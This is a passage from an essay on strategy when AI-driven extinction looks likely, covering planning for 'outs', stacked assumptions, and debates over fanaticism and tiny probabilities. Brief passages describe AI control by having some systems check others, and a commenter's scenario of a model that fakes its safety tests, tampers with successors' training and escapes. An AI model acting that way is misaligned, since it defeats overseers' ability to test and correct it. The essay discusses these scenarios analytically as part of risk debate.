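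He also distinguishes things that must go right for humanity to avoid extinction from "comfortable improbabilities", which a researcher's own plan needs but other routes to survival do not. He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and he thinks it reasonable to work on one of them even if the others will probably fail. Suppose that survival requires four independent things, each with a 20% chance. The chance of survival is then 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. A researcher who raises the chance of one of the four to 30% raises the chance of survival to 0.24%. Her work helps only if the other three go right, which has a 0.8% chance, so she is in effect planning for that 0.8%. She is justified in doing so because if any of the other three fails, everybody dies whatever she does.

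### When the lost worlds still count

A traveller lands late and has ten minutes to reach a gate that is fifteen minutes away. She can catch her connection only if it is delayed. If missing it is equally bad whatever she does, she should plan for a delay and run. But suppose the evening flight has one seat left and the rebooking desk is in the other direction. Now she also has to consider the likely case that her connection leaves on time, because then going to the desk gets her home tonight and running does not.

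Planning only for the worlds where success is possible is guaranteed to give the right answer when the acts being compared do as well as each other in every other world, whether or not they fail there. A losing Magic player usually meets this condition, since one lost game is as bad as another. But Wizards of the Coast says a player might concede to save time or to hide information from an opponent in a later game. She can get both benefits even when she has no chance of winning.

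If the acts do not do equally well in the other worlds, the comparison depends on *p* again. Call the acts X and Y. X is the better choice if

*p* × (X's advantage when the assumption is true) > (1 − *p*) × (Y's advantage when it is false).

When Y has no advantage in the unfavourable worlds, the right side is zero and *p* stops mattering. As *p* gets smaller, a smaller advantage for Y is enough to reverse the choice. So the people most tempted to condition on an assumption, those who think it very unlikely, have the least room for error about everything else. (The formula also takes *p* as fixed. An act that makes the assumption more likely to be true, such as getting governments to slow AI development, deserves credit for that as well.)

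Suppose a team can spend its last year either on scheme X, which relies on one optimistic idea about how AI systems work, or on general preparation Y, such as training people and building tools useful in many situations.

| | Probability of this kind of world | X succeeds | Y succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The optimistic idea is right | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| The optimistic idea is wrong | 95% | 0% | 1% |
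| Overall | 100% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

If the team plans only for the favourable world, it will choose X, which is four times as likely as Y to succeed there. But Y has the better overall chance. The favourable world contributes 0.05 × 5%, or 0.25%, to that chance, and the unfavourable ones contribute 0.95 × 1%, or 0.95%. Nearly four fifths of Y's chance therefore comes from worlds the team would have ignored.

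This mistake is easy to make because a 1% chance feels much like no chance. It is natural to summarize the third row of the table as "Nothing works unless the idea is right", but Y still has a 1% chance of working if the idea is wrong. The choice is also sensitive to numbers that nobody can estimate well. X would be better if the optimistic idea had more than a 6.25% chance of being right, or if Y's chance in the unfavourable worlds were below about 0.8%.

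A team that cannot settle such figures may do better to pursue both projects. If it could do both at full strength, and they succeeded or failed independently within each kind of world, the combined chance of success would be 2.15%. One team rarely has the resources for this, but a whole field often does, which is a reason for some people to work on unlikely schemes even when it would be a mistake for everyone to do so.

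### Piling up assumptions

Yudkowsky's April 2022 post attacks this kind of planning at length. He imagines a questioner who has a clever scheme for saving the world and proposes to act as if it will work, because everyone is dead anyway if it can't. Yudkowsky replies that such a person has mentally stepped out of reality, and that it is better to try to improve things in the real world, even though this will probably not be enough.

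One of his practical arguments is that people do not stop at one assumption. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they say that they are doomed if it is true and may as well assume it is not. If there were a sound argument for risking everything on something improbable, he writes, "you'd get to make exactly one of them, ever," and most people who reason this way are not keeping count. Suppose somebody makes five independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true. The plan fits 9% of the possible worlds after two assumptions, 2.7% after three, and 0.24%, or about one in 400, after all five.

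If all five assumptions were necessary for survival, the 0.24% of worlds where they all hold would include every surviving world, and it would be right to plan only for those. But the plan ignores the other 99.76%, and an alternative could easily do better in some of them. Suppose again that one scheme beats general preparation by 15 percentage points where its assumptions hold and never works elsewhere. If the scheme relies on a single assumption with a 5% chance of being true, general preparation has to succeed more than about 0.8% of the time elsewhere to be the better choice. If it relies on five assumptions that each have a 30% chance, general preparation has to succeed elsewhere only more than about once in 2,700 tries.

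A defender could reply that the assumptions may not be independent. If alignment is easy, several of them may be true for that same reason, and five assumptions at 30% each could then have a joint probability much closer to 30% than to 0.24%. This reply is fair if the defender can name the common cause, but it does not help people who added each assumption to get around a separate problem.

Yudkowsky also thinks that people's initial estimates are too high. He says that in a field this unforgiving, a scheme that looks certain to work even to him might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that looks 40% likely to work has no chance at all. He compares alignment to rocket prototypes and computer security, where untested designs usually fail, but he offers no data for the size of the discount. If X's 20% in the table were really 10%, its overall chance would fall to 0.5%, less than half of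 Y's. General preparation should be discounted too, though probably by less, since it does not depend on a single design working the first time.

Yudkowsky's complaint about leaving reality applies more to beliefs than to choices. A Magic player who plays as though she will draw End Hostilities should not bet her friends even money that she will. She has good reason to ignore the other draws when choosing how to play this turn, but not when betting. People who condition on alignment being easy can make the same mistake. They may first use the assumption to choose between two research projects, and later to decide whether a dangerous experiment is safe. Yudkowsky says that schemes based on such assumptions are often harmful, and that they take resources away from work that could help in the world as it appears to be.

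### Preparing for unforeseen luck

Yudkowsky accepts that what he calls a miracle may save humanity, but he thinks any particular miracle that somebody has bet on is much less likely to happen. He expects the worlds that survive to be ones where people faced their situation honestly and were ready for whichever miracle appeared.

Paul Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, is much more hopeful than Yudkowsky about survival, but he agrees with him on this point. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) advises against picking one hopeful assumption and planning as if it were true. Even if alignment turns out to be easy, he writes, a person who assumed so would probably have guessed the wrong way for it to be easy. He thinks people who expect doom do better to maximize the log odds of success, because this is a more robust way to benefit from lucky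 breaks they cannot predict.

The strength of this argument depends on how many kinds of lucky break are possible. Suppose there are 20, each with a 1% chance, and no two can happen together. A group that prepares for just one has a 50% chance of making use of it if it comes and no chance with any other, so its overall chance of success is 0.5%. A group that prepares in general has only a 5% chance of making use of whichever break comes, but its overall chance is 20% × 5%, or 1%. With only five such breaks, the general group's chance would be 0.25%, and specializing would be better.

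Yudkowsky's examples of general preparation include understanding what the real problems are and keeping a reputation for honesty, so that people will believe a warning or join a plan at short notice. One reader of Ladish's post compared such work to tidying up a computer program when you do not know where the bugs are. It is easier to see how tidying helps with a bug than how general preparation would help with, say, a sudden international agreement to stop building AI. Someone who spends years preparing should be able to name several quite different events in which the preparation would be useful.

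### When players do not know their outs

Ladish's readers made similar objections to the idea of outs. The most common was that people in the real world do not know what could save them, whereas a Magic player can list the cards in her deck. Something that looks like an out may not be one, and the outs people can think of may be a small fraction of those that exist. A person who relies entirely on the ones she knows may ruin several others without noticing. One reader added that the same problem arises even in moderately complicated games. If a player's best hope is that the next few turns will be less terrible than she expects, she should make generally good moves and not play for a particular card. He thought people should stop talking about outs once the advice had become "learn more about the game".

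Ladish agreed that outs are very hard to find, but denied that this made his approach different from Yudkowsky's, since people who don't know a path to victory will probably lose whatever they call their approach. He said he knew of no outs himself, but was working on things an out might require and hoping somebody would find one. He also expected that in most worlds where humanity wins, some people will have worked out what the outs were and played to them.

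His reply preserves the strategy by broadening it. Working on what an unknown out might require is general preparation, which is close to what Yudkowsky recommends. But in the worlds that survive, Ladish expects somebody to have seen the out coming, while Yudkowsky mostly expects surprise. Wizards of the Coast advises a losing Magic player who cannot identify her outs to complicate the game, for instance by declining even trades of creatures, so that there are more ways for something unexpected to happen. That is sensible when only one game is at stake, but in the real world added confusion can just as easily prevent a rescue as make one possible.

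Another objection was that the advice does not work for large numbers of people. One reader imagined a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership, and expected them to do many unrelated things, often at cross-purposes. A Magic player avoids this problem because she plays all her own cards. Suppose one group tries to win the trust of AI companies so that it can test their systems, while another organizes public campaigns against the same companies. Each plan has a 1% chance of saving the world if the other group does nothing, and a 0.5% chance if both groups act. Together they have about a 1% chance, no better than either group alone.

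Ladish told this reader that he worried less about people making dangerous plans than about people not trying to make good ones. He may have been right about the field in 2022, but his point doesn't help the two groups. They need to compare plans before they start and account for how much each plan would hurt the other's chances.

Another objection concerns the condition that all losses be equally bad. One reader pointed out that in many games the worst win is better than the best loss, which may not be true in life. A drastic step that improves the chance of survival by two percentage points could be worth a great deal of suffering, but one that improves it by 0.02 points might not be, even if no better step is available. A step can therefore be an out, meaning that it could work, without being worth taking.

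### Would the survivors have behaved well?

Yudkowsky argues for preparation partly because he pictures the surviving worlds as ones where people stayed level-headed. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, rejected this picture in a 2023 post called "Success without dignity". He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10% even if the groups working on the problem hardly grew and nobody had a surprising new insight.

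In Karnofsky's story, companies first build AI systems that are roughly as capable as people. These systems might be fairly easy to control with simple measures, such as training some of them to look for faults in the others. The companies then use large numbers of them to do safety research, document the dangers and watch for rogue systems before anyone builds something far more capable. Karnofsky admits that all of this could fail. He expects the effort to look like a "dumpster fire" from close up, as he thinks most successful human efforts do, and he compares it to a mosquito net with holes, which may still keep someone from getting malaria.

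Christiano also doubts Yudkowsky's picture. He does not think surviving worlds have the kind of plan Yudkowsky is looking for, and he thinks much of the probability of survival comes from worlds where the problem is easier than feared, although he aims his own research at the hard cases.

The disagreement is partly about how likely humanity is to survive a foolish response. Suppose that humanity has a 2% chance of responding sanely, and that a sane response gives it a 20% chance of survival. If a foolish response gives it a 0.1% chance, about 80% of the surviving worlds are ones where it responded sanely, as Yudkowsky expects. If a foolish response gives it a 2% chance, 83% of the surviving worlds are ones where it responded foolishly and got lucky, because foolish responses are so much more common.

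In both versions, though, behaving sanely makes survival at least ten times as likely, so what most survivors did is a poor guide to what anyone should do. If hardly anyone on a sinking ship wears a lifejacket, most of the survivors may not have worn one, but it would still have been wise to put one on.

People should plan mainly for the worlds where their work adds most to the overall chance of survival, rather than for the easiest worlds, even if most survivors live in those. Suppose that a project would add one percentage point to the chance of survival in easy worlds, where most people survive anyway, five points in middling worlds, and 0.05 points in hard ones. If these worlds have probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%, the project adds 0.1 points through the easy worlds, 1 point through the middling ones and 0.035 through the hard ones. About 88% of the gain comes from the middling worlds,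 so a person choosing how to carry out the project should think mostly about those. One reader of Christiano's list defended this kind of planning, saying that it is fine to concentrate on a set of easier worlds and make sure that those survive. But the reader warned against totally implausible assumptions, and thought it better to add something that could combine with a lucky break.

Karnofsky still stood by his post two years later. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he said that people might handle AI very well and all die anyway, or handle it very badly and get a great outcome. He rated humanity's actual performance close to 0 out of 10, yet the programme's summary puts his odds of a good result at about 50-50 if the recklessness continues. He also described an unpublished note called "Less Dignity, More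 Hope". He thought governments and companies had become less careful since 2023, but the technical news was better than he had expected. For two and a half years, AI systems had been capable enough to be worth studying but not capable enough to take over.

His historical examples are COVID-19, where he thinks most policy was poor but vaccines arrived quickly, and climate change, where cheap solar power may make up for bad decisions. They show that muddled efforts can succeed, but they are weaker evidence about extinction, because all past examples come from disasters that humanity survived. Vaccine makers could also study the virus after it had started killing people. Yudkowsky thinks that people will not get a second attempt with a sufficiently powerful AI. Christiano agrees that the first critical attempt has to work, but says that people can learn a lot from experiments and failures before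 it.

By late 2026 there was less time for such experiments. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports Christiano's view that, without a slowdown, there is a one in three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. This resembles the second stage of Karnofsky's story, and it depends on the first stage having gone well enough for people to trust the systems doing the research.

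Karnofsky also rejects the S-shaped success curve, on which small improvements do almost nothing at the bottom. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) explains why Anthropic loosened its safety commitments that February. He led the revision, and he has a large financial stake in the company through his wife, its president. He writes that, as the company prepared for stronger security rules, the old policy seemed to force it to choose between two approaches. It could throw "Hail Marys" (desperate long passes in football), which might give very strong protection but would probably waste a lot of effort, or it could improve its security step by step and hope that the rules would not apply soon. He aims to reduce risk on the margin, and he does not think that disaster is assured without dramatically better safety measures.

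Others still expect a sharp threshold. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a review of Yudkowsky's old predictions, imagines several generations of AI that seem fairly harmless. The next one is only slightly more capable, but it fakes its safety tests, tampers with the training of its successors and escapes. Steady progress in safety would give no warning of this.

Yet steady work can be worthwhile even if there is a threshold, provided nobody knows where it is. Suppose survival requires a certain number of units of safety work, and anything less fails completely. Someone who thinks the number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100 should think each extra unit adds a percentage point to the chance of survival. Someone who is sure that the number is at least 90, and that humanity will manage about 20, should think an extra unit adds nothing. The first person has good reason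 to spend the year on ordinary security improvements. The second needs something like a discovery that makes the problem much smaller, or an agreement that gives people decades more to work on it.

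## Is a very small chance of a vast good still worth pursuing?

The expected value of an act depends on how much it changes the chance of survival. Suppose humanity has a 3% chance of surviving and one person's career would raise it to 3.0001%. About eight billion people are alive, so this one-in-a-million gain is worth 8,000 lives in expectation. A career that raised the chance from 50% to 50.0001% would be worth the same 8,000 lives.

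A person who distrusts gambles on tiny chances may therefore be objecting to the low chance that the world survives, or to the low chance that her own work decides whether it does. The second chance is just as low in a hopeful world. Some alternatives to maximizing expected value depend on the world's chance of survival and others on the person's own contribution, and they give very different advice when the world is probably doomed.

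### The case for carrying on as before

*EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World*, a short LessWrong post, relays AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's argument that even if humanity is probably doomed, a serious attempt to save it still has a huge expected value. That value is comparable to saving one planet's civilisation for certain, though no longer to saving a civilisation spread across the cosmos. If a good future would hold 10²⁰ lives, even a one in ten billion chance of achieving it is worth ten billion lives. The post compares worrying about a fixed amount of doom to worrying about sunk costs. If disaster is at least 95% likely whatever anyone does, that 95% is the same for every option and cannot help anyone choose between them.

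Someone who keeps pursuing a very small chance of a vast good will almost certainly fail, and will know it throughout. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends such choices in *On expected utility, part 2*, where he gives three arguments for choosing a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives over saving one for certain.

He begins with a person who is indifferent between saving a given number of people for certain and saving twice as many if a coin lands heads. She should then be indifferent between saving one person for certain and saving two if one flip lands heads, four if two flips both do, and so on up to 128 if seven flips all do, which has a probability of about 0.8%. A 1% chance of saving a thousand people has better odds and would save more people, so she should prefer it to saving one person for certain.

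His second argument involves drawing one ball from an urn of a hundred numbered balls. The gamble saves a thousand people if ball 1 is drawn. Bob is one of them, and it makes no difference to him whether ball 1 or ball 2 saves him, since they are equally likely. So we can move Bob to ball 2, Sally to ball 3, and so on until every ball saves ten people. The gamble now saves ten people for certain, and no step made it better or worse.

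Carlsmith's last argument is about what the people in danger would want. If a thousand people are drowning, saving one at random gives each a 0.1% chance of living, while the gamble gives each a 1% chance. All of them would ask for the gamble. The same reasoning applies to the career that raises humanity's chance by one in a million. Saving a thousand randomly chosen people for certain would give each person on Earth a one-in-eight-million chance of being among them, while the career gives everyone a chance eight times as large.

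These arguments don't make losing any less bad. Carlsmith warns against using expected value as an excuse after losing, or quietly giving up on winning because the effort was always unlikely to succeed. He also notes that if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, the coin argument allows one to keep adding flips until the chance of success is as small as one likes. He counts this as a warning sign about the theory.

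A reader of his essay objected that anyone who is 99.9% sure of saving one person must have very clear evidence, while a 1% chance of saving a thousand may be a guess. This objection matters more for preventing extinction than for rescuing drowning people, because nobody can measure how much one career changes humanity's chances.

### When present lives are not enough

*Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, by the philosopher Petra Kosonen (2023), concludes that the case for working on the far future survives even if people ignore very small probabilities. According to *Summary*, a digest of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, she uses figures of about 2.5 lives saved by a $10,000 donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, and a one in ten billion reduction in the chance of extinction this century from spending the same amount on AI safety. The second figure is deliberately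 cautious and assumes that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction and that a billion dollars would remove a hundredth of that risk.

A pessimist would use different numbers. Suppose that a billion dollars would raise humanity's odds of survival by 1% of their current value, so that $10,000 buys a hundred-thousandth of that improvement. The table shows how many lives this is worth, first counting only people alive now, then counting the future people in two of Kosonen's scenarios. In both scenarios, the population stays at 11 billion and people live 80 years on average, so about 140 trillion people would live over a million years and a thousand times as many over a billion years.

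| Chance of survival now | Gain from $10,000 | Present lives | Lives over a million years | Lives over a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 210 million | 38 | 670,000 | 670 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | 14,000 | 14 million |
| One in a billion | 1 in 10 million billion | 0.0000008 | 0.014 | 14 |

At 5%, AI safety beats malaria nets fifteen times over without counting a single future person. The two are level at about 0.3%. At 0.1% the nets win unless future people count, and at one in a billion they win unless humanity would go on to last hundreds of millions of years. So as the outlook darkens, the case for carrying on depends more and more on the size of the future. (The comparison is a little unfair to AI safety, because a child saved from malaria in a doomed world may live only until the catastrophe.)

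### How much future does a dangerous world have?

A large future is hard to reconcile with great danger. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad shows that pessimism about extinction risk can lower the value of preventing extinction, or at least fail to raise that value.

His simplest model assumes that every century of human life has the same value *v*, and that every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, the next as well with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

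*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century this comes to four centuries' worth of value, and at 0.1% to nearly a thousand.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of getting through the century rises by *fr*. Getting through it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything after, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is

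*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20% in every century, halving it for this one raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, but the future beyond is worth only five centuries. If the risk is 2%, halving it raises the chance by one point, but that future is worth fifty centuries. The gain in both cases is worth half a century of human life, and even removing this century's risk entirely would be worth only one century.

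Pessimism does more to weaken the case for reducing risk when the reductions compared are equal in percentage points. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.001 × *v*/*r*, which is half the value of a century when the risk is 0.2% and a two-hundredth of that value when the risk is 20%.

Thorstad tries several assumptions that could restore the large value of reducing risk. If each century is better than the last by the same amount, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth only half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century at a 20% risk and almost 50,000 times as much at 0.2%, so pessimism about the risk lowers the cut's value even more. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century, starting from 20%, is worth five ninths as much as the present century.

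The argument does work if a short dangerous period is followed by safety, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% per century afterwards, so that humanity can expect 999 more centuries once it reaches safety. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of surviving it by 2 percentage points. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the second, so the expected gain is about 0.02 × 0.8 × 999, or 16 centuries. The gain falls to 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and to 0.1 if it lasts fifty, the same as if safety never came.

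His paper illustrates this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for one weekend, halving today's risk raises her chance of a long life from 64% to 72%, and she should spend heavily to do that. If the danger lasts a year, her chance of surviving is about 4 in 10³⁶, and halving today's risk barely changes that chance. She would do better to make the coming days pleasant.

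Thorstad doubts that safety will follow soon. Carl Sagan, and later the philosopher Toby Ord, hoped that humanity would grow wise enough to handle its technology, but Thorstad finds few details in their accounts of how this would happen. Uniting all nations would make extinction matter at most twenty times as much to the governments of countries that already hold 5% of the world's people, and he thinks the pessimist needs a far larger change. He sets aside the argument that AI itself could end the danger, for instance by giving control of civilisation to a single entity able to manage the remaining risks. That argument is decisive for people who fear AI above all, because if a well-aligned superintelligence would make the world safe, the dangerous period is short, however bad the odds of getting through it.

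Suppose the world faces a 97% risk of doom this century. If every later century is as dangerous, surviving this one is worth only about 1.03 centuries, because the world will almost certainly not survive the next. If the risk drops to 0.1% afterwards, surviving this century is worth a thousand centuries. The same one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving this century is therefore worth nearly a thousand times more in the second case.

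A pessimist should therefore ask whether a 0.1% chance of survival comes from one danger or several. Humanity might face a single danger that it has one chance in a thousand of surviving, or ten in a row that it has a 50% chance of surviving each time, since 0.5¹⁰ is also about 0.1%. Removing the single danger would save the world, while removing the first of the ten would only raise the chance of reaching safety from 0.1% to 0.2%. Thorstad's result means that nobody can count trillions of future people among the benefits of survival without some reason to expect that a world that survives once will keep surviving. The lives of people now alive count in full even without such a reason.

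### Fanaticism

Suppose the pessimist has such a reason, and the future really would be vast. The case for pursuing survival at a one-in-a-billion chance then rests on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous good. Many philosophers think something is wrong with any theory that lets such products determine what people do.

By the usual definition, given in *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020), a theory is fanatical if, for any certain good, however large, and any probability above zero, however small, it would be better to have some greater good at that probability. Wilkinson's example is a donor with $2,000 who can either buy bed nets that will certainly prevent one death or fund research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the distant future. The research has a minute chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives. Maximizing expected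 value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to avoid the conclusion that a very small chance of a vast good is worth pursuing. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers her chance of getting it by only a thousandth of its value, so each looks well worth taking. After 50,000 trades, she has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ more years, and she dies that night.

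Anyone who evaluates these tickets has three options. She can accept the final ticket, which is fanaticism (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness). She can refuse one of the trades, turning down an arbitrarily large improvement to avoid a tiny extra risk, which they call timidity. Or she can hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

A fanatic also has trouble defending work on humanity's survival in particular, because she must abandon it for any less likely project with a large enough payoff. Beckstead and Thomas prove, from weak assumptions, that a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. The donor who moved her money from bed nets to AI safety because the future is so large would then have to move it to positronium research if she thought that likelier to produce infinitely many lives.

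### Ignoring very small chances

The oldest remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Bradley Monton proposes this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), and Nicholas Smith has defended a similar view. Monton argues that always maximizing expected utility can lead people to take gambles that will almost certainly leave them poor and close to death, without the prizes they hoped for. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set the threshold for ignoring a probability at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which most such men ignored. Condorcet, a mathematician of the same period, set it at 1 in 144,768.

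Monton also stresses that people live only once. A casino can rely on expected values because it takes thousands of bets, but one person may never see any of her long shots succeed. Wilkinson replies that this is a better argument about a person's own life than about morality. How the world goes depends on many people's decisions, and if they all take worthwhile long shots, some will succeed. His reply works well for separate long shots, such as thousands of unrelated medical research projects. It is weaker for extinction, where everyone's efforts affect a single outcome and humanity has only one chance at it.

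A more basic problem with discounting is that the result depends on how outcomes are grouped. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival, made up of a thousand different routes with a one-in-a-million chance each, such as a particular treaty or technical discovery. Two people who agree on these facts can still reach different conclusions under Buffon's threshold. One who looks at the routes separately ignores all of them and concludes that there is no chance of survival, while one who treats survival as a single outcome sees a 0.1% chance, ten times the threshold, and takes it seriously.

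Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that any theory that ignores improbable possibilities depends on how people divide those possibilities up. Kosonen makes the same point about risks. The chance of extinction by an asteroid on 4 January 2055 falls below any sensible threshold, but the chance of extinction by a pandemic sometime this century does not.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version of discounting, which they call tail discounting, though they do not endorse it. It ranks all the outcomes of an act from worst to best and ignores a small share of the probability at each end, except to break ties. The thousand routes all end in survival, so they share a place in the ranking, and it no longer matters how many there are.

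Tail discounting ignores very unlikely outcomes, but it still counts small increases in the probability of outcomes that are likely enough. Suppose the slice at each end has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and an act raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.1001%. The part of survival outside the slice then rises from 0.09% to 0.0901%. The gain of one in a million counts in full, even though it is a hundred times smaller than the threshold. But if the chance of survival is below 1 in 10,000, all of it lies inside the slice, and small improvements to it count only as tie-breakers.

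The remaining problems concern the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a very slightly higher chance, just above it, of creating one. And if the threshold is 1 in 100,000, the theory still endorses giving up any certain good for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize, which is hardly less reckless. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of discounting leads to either fanatical verdicts or circular preferences. Kosonen (2022) describes a money pump in her doctoral thesis, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the person worse off, and regards it as a difficult challenge for discounters.

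### Ignoring one's own small contribution

Many people who say that a tiny chance is not worth pursuing mean their own chance of making a difference. Kosonen answers them by supposing that an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, and that a million people each have a cheap interceptor with a 1 in 100,000 chance of stopping it. If everybody launches, the chance of stopping the asteroid is 99.995%. But each interceptor's chance of success is below Buffon's threshold, so if everybody ignored chances that small, nobody would launch and they would all die.

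She concludes that people should ask whether the group has a reasonable chance of making a difference. A commenter on the *Summary* doubts that someone who cares only about results can accept this, since that person controls one interceptor, not what the other 999,999 people do, and so seems to have no reason to care about the group's chance. This is a fair objection to people who discount small chances and need an answer to the asteroid case. People who maximize expected value don't have this problem, because a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving eight billion lives is worth 80,000 lives to them, and one launch could be worth up to that much if the others are likely to fail.

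Pruss (2022) offers discounters another option, which is to discount policies rather than single decisions, because small chances add up over a lifetime. Suppose each week of a researcher's work raises humanity's chance of survival by 1 in 100,000. If she applies Buffon's threshold to each week separately, she never works. If she applies it once, to the policy of working for 2,000 weeks, the gain is about two percentage points and she takes the job. This helps her, but someone whose whole career adds only one in a million is still below the threshold.

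Wanting to make a difference can also mean wanting to avoid the risk of making none. The philosopher Hilary Greaves told 80,000 Hours that anyone who wants to be fairly sure of having made some difference should not work on preventing extinction, because one person's contribution will almost certainly not change the outcome. She added that this differs from ordinary risk aversion, which concerns how well things go, regardless of who made them go well.

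Greaves, Thomas and colleagues argue in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022) that aversion to the risk of making things worse can conflict with benevolence. It can lead people to reject an option that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of success as the alternative, and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose a ship is sailing east to look for a lifeboat that is equally likely to have drifted east or west. If the captain stays on course and the boat is in the east, the ship will save 100 people. If the captain turns west and the boat is there, the ship will arrive sooner and save 101. Turning is plainly better, since it gives the same chance of a rescue and would save one more person. But compared with staying on course, turning has an even chance of saving 100 fewer people and an even chance of saving 101 more, so a captain who hates the risk of making things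 worse may not turn.

*Better difference-making views*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests repairs. One is to sort each option's results from worst to best and compare them in order. The captain then compares no survivors with no survivors and 101 with 100, and turns the ship. This does little for work to prevent extinction, because a career that adds one in a million to the chance of survival has the same sorted results as staying at home in all but a millionth of cases. Someone who strongly dislikes making no difference will still prefer bed nets, and so will everyone who shares her dislike, even if together they could have saved the world.

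### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows for caution without any threshold. If an agent has a chance *p* of a good outcome and otherwise gets nothing, she multiplies the good outcome's utility by *r*(*p*) instead of *p*. The function *r*, which is unrelated to Thorstad's *r*, expresses her attitude to risk and runs from 0 when *p* is 0 to 1 when *p* is 1. A cautious person's function might be *p*², which gives an even chance a weight of 1/4 and a 10% chance a weight of 1/100.

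This gives low odds of survival much less weight than expected value does. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², raising *p* by a small amount Δ raises the weight on survival by about 2*p*Δ. That is Δ when *p* is 50%, a tenth of Δ at 5%, and a five-hundredth of Δ at 0.1%. A career that raises the chance of survival by one in a million is therefore worth as much as saving 800 people for certain if the odds of survival are 5%, and 16 people if they are 0.1%.

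Beckstead and Thomas point out that Buchak's theory does not by itself prevent fanaticism. If a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion, a prize a million times larger makes up for the difference, and such a prize always exists if there is no limit on how good outcomes can be. The theory can also count against survival, because Kosonen thinks there is a real chance that suffering will make the future worse than extinction, and a cautious agent gives that possibility extra weight.

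### Why not just put a limit on value?

A more direct remedy is to hold that value, or the utility people assign to it, has a ceiling. Past some point, adding more happy lives would barely improve the world, so no outcome would be good enough to justify pursuing a minute chance of it. Carlsmith says fanaticism is one reason he is interested in this idea.

Wilkinson, like Beckstead and Thomas, replies that a ceiling makes people's choices depend on things that should be irrelevant. In a crude version, good lives count fully up to ten billion and not at all beyond that. Somebody must choose between saving one billion people for certain and an even chance of saving five billion. If there are no other good lives, the gamble is better, because it saves 2.5 billion on average. But if nine billion people lived well in a distant galaxy long ago, the ceiling leaves room for only one billion more,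 so the gamble is worth half a billion and the certain rescue is better. The choice doesn't affect anyone in that galaxy, but whoever makes it would need to know how many people lived well there. In Wilkinson's version, the earlier lives were in ancient Egypt, so people would have to study Egyptology before deciding whom to help.

Beckstead and Thomas have another argument, which applies to every form of timidity. It starts with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 people, with a 0.1% chance of saving 999, is clearly better. The next improvement raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such steps, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and nobody is saved in the 0.1% case. A timid theory must at some point rank this below the original 10% chance, even though every step added a vast benefit and gave up one life in a rare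 case.

Wilkinson thinks that people who recoil from fanaticism should trust that reaction less. In studies he cites, subjects would not pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss, and mock jurors convicted as readily on fingerprint evidence that was wrong one time in a hundred as on evidence wrong one time in a million. If people treat 1% as zero, their sense that a one-in-a-billion chance is not worth pursuing is weak evidence that it isn't.

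This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a 1% or 0.1% chance is hopeless. It is a weaker defence of fanaticism, since a person can be bad at judging small probabilities and still be right that she should not base her life on a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance.

### Five per cent, one in a thousand, one in a billion

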